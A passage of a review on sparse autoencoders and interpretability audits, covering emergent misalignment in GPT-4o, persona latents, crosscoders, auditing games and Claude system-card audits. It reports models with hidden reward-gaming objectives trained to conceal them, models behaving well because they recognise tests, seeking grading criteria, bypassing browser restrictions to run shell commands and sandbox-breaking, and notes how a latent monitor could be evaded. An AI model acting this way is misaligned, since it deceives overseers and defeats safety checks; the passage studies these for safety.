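Whether the measure prevents absorption depends on how one counts the bits. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents, naming an active latent takes 14 bits. If the code must name every active latent, the absorbed dictionary saves 14 bits whenever the word "short" appears, so it still scores better. But a better code can use the fact that "short" always implies "starts with S", so that the general latent adds no bits. The clean dictionary should then score better, because "starts with S" is a shorter description than "starts with S, except for short and several other words".

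Gauderis and colleagues extend the idea from dictionaries to whole models. They treat the model's behaviour as fixed and try to divide it into parts with short descriptions. They set a minimum accuracy and choose the simplest explanation that meets it, rather than trading accuracy against simplicity. Each part's description must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. Saying only that a layer computes "a mathematical function" would fail this requirement, as would the transcoder in the toy example if the test included inputs such as (1.1, 1, 1).

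The tolerance would have to be set carefully in a deep model. If each of 60 layers enlarged an incoming error by 10%, a small error at the start would be about 300 times as large at the end. The choice of test inputs matters just as much, because an explanation that is accurate on ordinary text may still be wrong about "violet harbour". Including interventions in the tests helps only if they act on the relevant part of the model.

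Simplicity for human readers is also hard to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and the description length depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues try to avoid asking people by computing an upper limit on complexity from the model's structure.

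The proposal is mainly theoretical and was published as a workshop paper. Nobody seems to have used either version to choose between decompositions of a frontier-scale model. It is a sensible standard for comparing methods, but there is no evidence yet that it would select more accurate explanations of models that large.

### What more compute can fix

More compute brings a dictionary closer to the minimum of its training loss, so it can fix only the defects that a dictionary at that minimum would not have. Missing features are the clearest example of a fixable defect. A larger dictionary trained on more text should learn more of them, although the GPT-4 results suggest that progress will be slow and that very rare features may never appear.

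Repeatability also improves with more training data, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the larger run's after 5 million tokens. After 50 million, 29% did, and reconstruction was already close to the larger run's. A developer who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore have a dictionary whose latents were still changing.

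More data does not guarantee full agreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the data grows, but only if training succeeds and a single set of features gives the lowest loss. If several sets do equally well, more data can't determine which one training finds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion training tokens.

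Absorption is worse in this respect because it lowers the training loss. Chanin and colleagues prove this for their toy case, and Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not consistently reduce absorption. Larger dictionaries tend to increase it. Reducing it requires changing the training objective. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the general latents have to reconstruct activations without the specific ones. Similarly, a bigger transcoder may not be more faithful, because it has more spare latents with which to memorise common inputs. Reducing the nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers also seems to require a different kind of dictionary, unless researchers accept many more active latents.

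More compute does, however, allow better checks. Comparing a dictionary with one trained from a second seed, or on a randomised copy of the model, requires training another dictionary, which takes about as much compute as the first. The leading companies have enough compute for this, but there seem to be no published comparisons of this kind for the large dictionaries trained on GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet or Kimi K2 Thinking.

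## Have these methods found the causes of known model failures?

Sparse latents have helped researchers explain several known failures, including one in GPT-4o, but researchers had deliberately created most of them. No one seems to have used a bilinear method to diagnose a failure in a large language model. In the closest case, Pearce and colleagues found from a digit classifier's weights that it had overfit to edge pixels.

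### From a failure to a repair

To diagnose the hypothetical coding assistant, researchers would collect prompts on which it writes insecure code and similar prompts on which it doesn't. They would run the model on both sets and rank the latents by how much their average activity differs between them. They would then read the texts that activate the top latents to infer a possible cause. To test it, they would suppress those latents on the first set of prompts and activate them on the second. If the behaviour changed as expected, they would repair the model, for example by retraining it on corrected data, and retest it on prompts they hadn't used in the search.

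In this case, checking which phrases appear only in the failing prompts would reveal "violet harbour" without an autoencoder. Latents should help more when the trigger is a concept that people can express in many ways, such as any sign that the year is 2024.

If an earlier version of the model doesn't have the fault, researchers can compare the two versions on the same prompts, a method called model diffing.

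### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice in eight fields, with 6,000 examples for each. A model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

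To see what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. On 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, they compared each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, added each one's direction to the original model's activations, and had another model grade the answers. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the strength of the addition so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They then identified the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.

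The strongest of these, the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several other latents relate to sarcasm, including one that activates on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens them because they make those answers more likely. The characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the misbehaviour spreads.

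### Were the persona latents the cause?

Activating the toxic persona latent can produce misalignment. Steering away from it stops misalignment, but this result is harder to interpret because steering with quite different latents has the same effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined latents that had become less active after the bad-advice training. Increasing one of them, which is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, with under 1% of answers incoherent. A latent for sad news was also among the ten best at restoring good behaviour. But suppressing many of these latents did little to make the original model misbehave. OpenAI therefore regards them as protecting against misalignment, and the persona latents as actively causing it.

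The explanation also leaves many questions unanswered. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which one of the sarcasm latents did increase. No single latent reproduced the mix of bad behaviours seen in any fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how these latents interact may require tracing circuits, which they did not do.

Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, provided some support for the persona explanation. When OpenAI trained a version of o3-mini to write insecure code, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Someone could therefore have arrived at the persona idea just by reading that text. OpenAI says that reading such text is useful for understanding current reasoning models, but may not remain so.

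### A repair that didn't need the latents

Further fine-tuning on good examples produced a lasting repair. After 35 steps with four examples of secure code each, the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code fell to 0.1%. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, it was 0.5%. On a wider range of tests, every kind of bad behaviour decreased, though some had not returned to the original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the repair worked better on the broader misalignment than on the insecure coding that led to it.

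None of this required an autoencoder. A developer who knew only that the training data was bad would probably have tried good data first.

Latents may be more useful as an early warning. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. However, someone who read 100 random examples from the 5% dataset would have a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one bad example. They might not recognise subtly wrong medical advice, and they would have no particular reason to expect that it could make a model malicious in general.

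The same latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. Wang and colleagues repeated the search using those tests and found one latent for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. Activating either latent increased the bad behaviour.

Wang and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as a fairly easy case, since they already knew the behaviour, could grade it automatically and had fine-tuned the model only briefly. They also came across an unplanned failure, in which an internal version of GPT-4o without refusal training sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their lives. Fine-tuning on harmless data could triple this version's misalignment score. They suspect that the original training caused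 the behaviour, but they did not explore the increase further.

### Testing the explanation in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. They chose about 30 latents per model, from those that had changed most, whose descriptions seemed relevant. A fifth of these caused misalignment when activated. Activating the strongest, a latent for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

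In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents from the same pool. These produced misalignment at average rates of 0.06% to 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents, so selecting latents by their descriptions clearly worked better than selecting at random. Three of the four effective latents in Llama also appeared in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a parallel study that selected latents differently.

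However, how strongly a latent caused misalignment did not predict how well it could reduce it. The latents that caused misalignment most strongly in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently re-align models fine-tuned in different fields, although another Gemma 2 latent reduced misalignment to about 1%.

Vetter and colleagues then tried to find out where the persona latents come from. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the latents most and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The search identified a plausible source in the data, but content alone was not enough to explain the misalignment.

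### Ranking latents by their effect

A large change in a latent's activity is weak evidence that the latent matters. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the change and the effect of steering the latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point more generally and adds that a latent's effect depends on the intervention.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank latents by their estimated effect instead. Take a prompt and a bad answer to it. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and g the slope of the answer's loss with respect to a, where the loss is lower when the answer is more probable. For a latent with direction d, the attribution is

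δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

This method uses a slope, as attribution patching does, to estimate how much the loss would rise if researchers set the activation's component along d to its average value.

For example, suppose latent A is 4 units above its average and has a slope of −0.01, while latent B is 1 unit above its average and has a slope of −0.3. A's attribution is 0.04 and B's is 0.3, so B ranks first even though A is further from its average.

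The method then repeats the calculation for a good answer to the same prompt and subtracts the result. If A's slope is again −0.01, its difference is zero. A makes both answers more likely, perhaps because it just represents the topic. If B's slope is now +0.2, its attribution for the good answer is −0.2 and the difference is 0.5, because B makes the bad answer more likely and the good one less likely.

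This ranking can use answers from the faulty model alone, as long as the prompts sometimes lead to good answers and sometimes to bad ones. If "violet harbour" made the coding assistant write insecure code every time, there would be no good answer to compare with the bad ones.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour than the top 100 by activity change, and the average effects were larger. They tested the latents by steering and report no lasting repair.

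Surprisingly, the same latent came first in both cases. It is most active on emotionally charged political argument, and activating it in models without the faults increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. I doubt this means the two failures share a cause, because pushing a model towards extreme language could plausibly make many kinds of bad behaviour more common. Testing the latent on unrelated failures would help settle this.

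### Deleting a misleading cue

Marks and colleagues used sparse latents both to diagnose a failure and to repair it. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

Their procedure, SHIFT, first uses the circuit method described earlier to find the latents that contribute to the classifier's accuracy. People then inspect each latent and delete those they judge irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues found 67 latents and deleted 55, such as those that promote words associated with women. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still deleted.

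The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table shows the accuracy for profession, for gender (where 50% is chance), and for profession in the worst-performing of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deleting and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
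| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

I think this is the most complete diagnosis. Deleting the latents removed the fault, and the repaired classifier worked on data where the misleading cue no longer helped. Still, anyone who looked through the training biographies would have noticed that all the professors were men. The people judging the latents had also designed the experiment, so they knew what the cue was. SHIFT is useful mainly because it can repair a classifier when no balanced training data exists.

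The result also depends on which autoencoder is used. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), replacing the general autoencoder with a specialised one raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 76.0% to 88.5%. The specialised autoencoder had latents for relevant features that the general one had left in its reconstruction error.

### Crosscoders and false differences

OpenAI used one dictionary for GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, which works if the model's representations stay similar. Wang and colleagues warn that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from two models at once. Each latent has one activity f for both, but a separate direction for each model:

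base model's activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

chat model's activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

plus offsets. If a latent's base direction has length zero, the latent appears to represent something that fine-tuning introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference is often wrong.

The shrinkage described earlier for ordinary autoencoders is one reason a concept can look new in the chat model when the base model already had it. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.04 in the base model, and the sparsity penalty is 0.1 per unit. Minimizing the sum of error and penalty lowers each strength by 0.05, or to zero if it is already below that. The chat strength becomes 0.95 and the base strength becomes 0, so the concept seems to exist only in the chat model.

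The other problem is that a crosscoder can represent a shared concept with two latents, one for each model. The standard penalty adds up the lengths of the base and chat directions, so it is no higher for two latents than for one shared latent. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents avoids this, because the second latent counts toward the limit.

Minder and colleagues compared a standard crosscoder with one that limits the number of active latents, using Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as unique to the chat model, but most of them were not. Most of the latents that the other crosscoder labelled this way were unique to the chat model, including several related to refusal and one related to false statements by the user.

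They also replaced the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructs with its reconstruction for the chat model, using all the latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and 78% on the first nine tokens measured. But over whole responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the gap as its latents did, so a cause could easily lie in that error, which nobody can interpret. The study explains differences between two small models and does not trace a particular failure. Its method also can't distinguish a new chat latent from an existing one that is now active in different situations.

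### Language switching, tool use and reasoning

*Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen team ranked latents by their activity on the faulty answer, found a highly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese text. This shows that the latent was needed for the Chinese output, but it doesn't explain why the model switched languages, since one would expect a latent for Chinese to be active whenever a model writes Chinese. A reader would also have noticed the fault without any tools.

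The Qwen team's fixes may be more valuable than its diagnoses. In further training, the team penalizes activity in the latents for the unwanted language, which targets the fault directly. Endless repetition is rare, so the team activates repetition latents to generate examples, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model against them.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) studies agents that call tools unnecessarily. It trains sparse autoencoders and looks for latents that track whether the model decides to call a tool. It uses these latents to estimate a constant push towards calling, separate from the push that comes from their activity on a given prompt. It tests causation by pushing in the opposite direction along the same latents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a deployed model, includes case studies of misrepresented tool results and unexpected language switching,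 and lists sparse latents and attribution graphs among the methods of its alignment assessment.

Reasoning failures are harder to diagnose this way. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme examined an exchange in which an AI assistant gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the correct answer is 88. In an ordinary autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B, the most active latents on this exchange concerned digits and arithmetic. A second autoencoder, trained on activations averaged over a whole turn, had a highly active latent for incorrect answers to number puzzles. This latent is a useful warning sign of a wrong answer, but it doesn't show why the assistant made the mistake, and the researchers report no intervention on it.

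Latents that seem to represent reasoning may not do so. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested such latents by inserting tokens associated with reasoning into other text, and by having a language model search for counterexamples. For the latents that didn't respond simply to the inserted tokens, the search found texts that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate them. In a small experiment, steering with the latents barely changed benchmark results. If a "reasoning" latent is inactive before a wrong answer, that is therefore little evidence that its inactivity caused the error.

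## What have sparse features contributed to safety audits of released models?

An auditor looks for problems that nobody has reported yet, without knowing whether there are any. In the cases above, researchers already knew how the model misbehaved and looked for the cause. One way to test auditing methods is to hide a problem in a model and see which auditors find it.

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran what they called an auditing game. They gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, even where the grading is mistaken. Training documents described dozens of supposed grading errors, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit these errors, including some it had only read about. The researchers also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

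Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. Access evidently matters a great deal, but the result doesn't show how much of the success was due to the autoencoders and how much to the data. A team that searched the data for one of the model's odd behaviors could find documents explaining it. An objective that arose by accident would probably have no such documents, so latents might matter more in that case.

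### Did Claude behave well because it recognised the test?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in September 2025, describes an audit that used sparse latents. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. But over 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

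The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model, taken during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots, then compared each latent's average activity in an early snapshot and in the final model. On the honeypots, activity grew most in a latent they labelled "fake or suspicious content". Latents for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also grew more active on some of the misalignment tests. The researchers measured honeypot activity only on the prompts, so the growth there couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests. Latent activity on ordinary documents hardly changed.

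A check that needs no autoencoder pointed the same way. If a token's score is s in the new model and s₀ in an older one, sampling from

s + α(s − s₀)

exaggerates whatever changed between them. With α = 1, a token whose score rose from 1 to 2 gets a 3. Exaggerating the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests more often, and often earlier in its answer.

The researchers then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from the four latents, from six others for things like fantasy or living in a simulation, and from four directions computed without an autoencoder. They computed one of those directions by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario". Steering away from any of the fourteen made the model mention tests less often. In some cases it also made the model misbehave, on at most 8 to 9%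 of the prompts. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

This is good evidence that recognising tests can suppress misbehaviour, but the latents explain only a little of what the model does without steering. The researchers took 1,000 responses from the early snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the latents' activity predicted which responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

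Besides making a test look real, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent may make the model worse at detecting real wrongdoing, because the latent promotes words like "fraud". One transcript counts against this explanation. With the latent suppressed, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" even though it wrote that doing so violated the policy.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite this finding. Even the model's worst result was no worse than that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without steering. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests and recommended making audits of model internals a standard part of testing before release.

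### Following up suspicious latents in Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used latents mostly to suggest what to investigate further. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Latents for bugs and deception were active, which raised the possibility that the model was lying.

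An attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it answered, a latent for "ends in 91" from this earlier calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. Latents for deception were active after the model had written its answer, which suggests that it then represented its own report as misleading. Someone who saw only that deception latents were active in the transcript could easily have concluded that the model gave the answer in order to deceive.

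In another case, the model had been rewarded during training for answering 48 to a problem about the area of a triangle, because the answer key was wrong. The model repeatedly calculated that the area was 24, wrote 48 and then wrote complaints about its mistake. In the graph, "48" traced back to a latent for saying that number, which was already active while the model read the problem. A latent for panic and anxiety was active on such episodes, but also on many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress, so its activity alone is a poor sign of a conflict between the calculated answer and the rewarded one.

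Latents also helped investigate a language-switching fault like the one in *Qwen-Scope*. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning. A latent for Russia became active partway through the prompt, long before the answer, which suggests that the model switched languages because it had guessed the user's native language was Russian.

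None of the misbehaviour that Anthropic found in Opus 4.6 was serious enough to affect its decision to deploy the model.

### Monitoring a model while it trains

The Opus 4.6 researchers also monitored latents on a sample of training transcripts. One group of latents for recognising tests was active for a relevant reason on about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from broken tasks, such as a request to prove a false theorem or query an empty database, where the model treated the task as a possible test. In most cases the model also wrote that it might be in a test, so a text search might have found many of the same transcripts.

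For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic did this on a larger scale. The procedure had four steps:

- An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour and distress.
- For each sampled transcript, it took the highest activity that each of these latents reached, and flagged the transcript if that was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
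- A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the latent was active for dull reasons, for example because the model was reading about deception.
- People read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

The filtering is essential because the threshold flags about 1% of transcripts for each latent even if nothing is wrong. With a million transcripts, that would be about 10,000 false flags each.

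In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. Latents for snooping and bypassing security were active as it did so. In a third, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A latent for guilt and shame was active as it considered emptying them. The solution was valid, but rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as morally binding.

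Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that this monitoring exposed, which may be the most practical use of latents in any of these audits. It never trained the model directly on the latents' activity, whereas the Qwen team did so to discourage unwanted languages. Such training could backfire with a latent for deception, because the model might learn to represent deception along another direction, where the monitor would no longer detect it.

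The flagged episodes don't show how many similar ones the monitoring missed. Monitoring starts from a list of concepts that people thought to include, plus latents they had noticed in earlier investigations. If absorption has split "deception" across several latents, a threshold on the most obvious one could miss some cases.

### Too many latents to read

Sparse codes have few active latents at each token, but many across a whole transcript. If 100 latents are active at each of 2,000 tokens, a reader has 200,000 activations to interpret, most of which concern syntax or word choice. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of activations.

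The turn-averaged autoencoder, which the previous section mentioned for its success with a number puzzle, is an attempt to reduce this burden. For a turn of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme computed

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n

and trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild x̄. In the example above, a reader would have 100 activations instead of 200,000. They trained this autoencoder and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public collection of a million conversations, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two.

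In the first test, the judge had to use a turn's latents to pick it out from ten random turns. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary latents have an advantage in this test because they often respond to specific phrases in the turn. In the second test, the judge chose which set of latents described a turn more completely, and it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. The fellows also report that the latents remained good on turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

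These results are preliminary, and neither test involved finding a hidden problem. Averaging could make some problems harder to find. Suppose the hypothetical coding assistant writes a 2,000-token answer with a security hole in just five tokens, and the activation has a component of 20 along the insecure-code direction at those tokens and zero elsewhere. Its average over the turn is 20 × 5/2,000 = 0.05, which the autoencoder might well miss. The Mythos monitoring uses the highest activity instead, which would still be 20. But with that measure, a single irrelevant token can make a transcript look suspicious, so an auditor would probably want both.

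### When an audit finds nothing

The Sonnet 4.5 result was evidence of a problem. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the problem may be absent or the method may have missed it.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again compared latents between snapshots and saw nothing particularly concerning. On the agentic misalignment tests, latents for science-fiction AIs had become less active during training. A separate experiment steered the model along four directions derived from contrasting prompts rather than sparse latents. One direction moderately increased misbehaviour in the automated audits, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Misbehaviour stayed near zero with all four directions on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

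However, the steering had not made the model believe that the blackmail scenario was real. Anthropic checked with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. After steering, the model almost never wrote that it was in a test, but in a fairly high share of the transcripts the oracle's descriptions still showed signs that it recognized the test. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 would act if it took the scenario seriously.

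Outside testers had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo expected to need substantial further experiments to get useful evidence.

Interpretability tools have continued to find signs of awareness that later models don't express in writing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader.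 The summary credits interpretability tools in general, so we can't attribute either finding to sparse latents in particular.

The overall risk ratings have depended on much more than latents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported no new concerning alignment properties and described the alignment risk of Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, as very low. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low for Mythos 5.1, and it kept that rating for Opus 5.5 later in the month. Anthropic attributed the change to a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Earlier audits of the models' internals had not led it to rate the risk that high.

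Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe misalignment across many situations has not gone unnoticed. Only one is the alignment assessment, and the others concern experience with earlier models and the training process. The report also lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects. The coding assistant's trigger phrase would be an example of such a context.

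This problem is growing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released that November, more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, but rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

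### Who can repeat these audits?

These audits require access to a model's activations, which outsiders seldom have for closed models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, had ordinary API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. It ran five tasks on AI research ability and did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

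Most outside scrutiny therefore focuses on the reports. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google, but does not evaluate the models themselves. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators are mostly models from the same family as the one they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to the Mythos monitoring, in which a Claude model decided which flagged transcripts people should see.

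Anthropic's practice is hard to compare with that of its competitors. OpenAI's detailed work on persona latents in GPT-4o was on models that its researchers had made misbehave, not on a candidate for release. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained in late 2025 that Google's overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro often described a test without giving the result, and added that Anthropic's much longer report sometimes did the same.

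Outsiders can run this kind of audit on open models with published dictionaries, such as Gemma 3 27B. They could hide an objective in such a model, give every team the weights and training data but only some teams the latents, and measure how much the latents help. This would isolate the latents' contribution better than the original game did, though on a model well below frontier scale.

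## Do sparse features work better than simpler tools?

Sparse latents have helped with some diagnoses and audits, but a simpler tool might have helped as much. For detection, the usual alternative is a linear probe, which uses labelled texts to fit a direction w so that w·x is high when the activation x comes from a text with some property. An even simpler method, difference of means, sets w to the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. Both methods need labels for each property but little compute. Training a dictionary needs no labels but takes a great deal of compute for a large model.

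In published comparisons, mostly on models with up to 9 billion parameters, the simpler tools have usually won.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether latents help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected latents to do best on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have fewer coincidental patterns in the training data to use than an ordinary probe, which can use any pattern in the activation.

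They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts came with jailbreaks. Others contained a harmful request but only asked something innocent about it, such as how many words it had. Another 3,850 prompts from other collections had new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as listing synonyms.

The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A single latent did much worse. With about 20 latents, the sparse probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

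The latents did reveal a flaw in the data. A latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless training prompts included questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, since a single task could be unrepresentative. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. Their baseline was whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, did best on validation data. They then added sparse probes to the choices and checked whether results on separate test data improved.

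With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked the sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Sparse probes also brought no meaningful improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, although these harder conditions should have favoured latents. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

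Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents in detecting biology-related misuse. Its method used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activity, sparse probes won on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%. They then let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, with one learned vector to select tokens and another to score them. The figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

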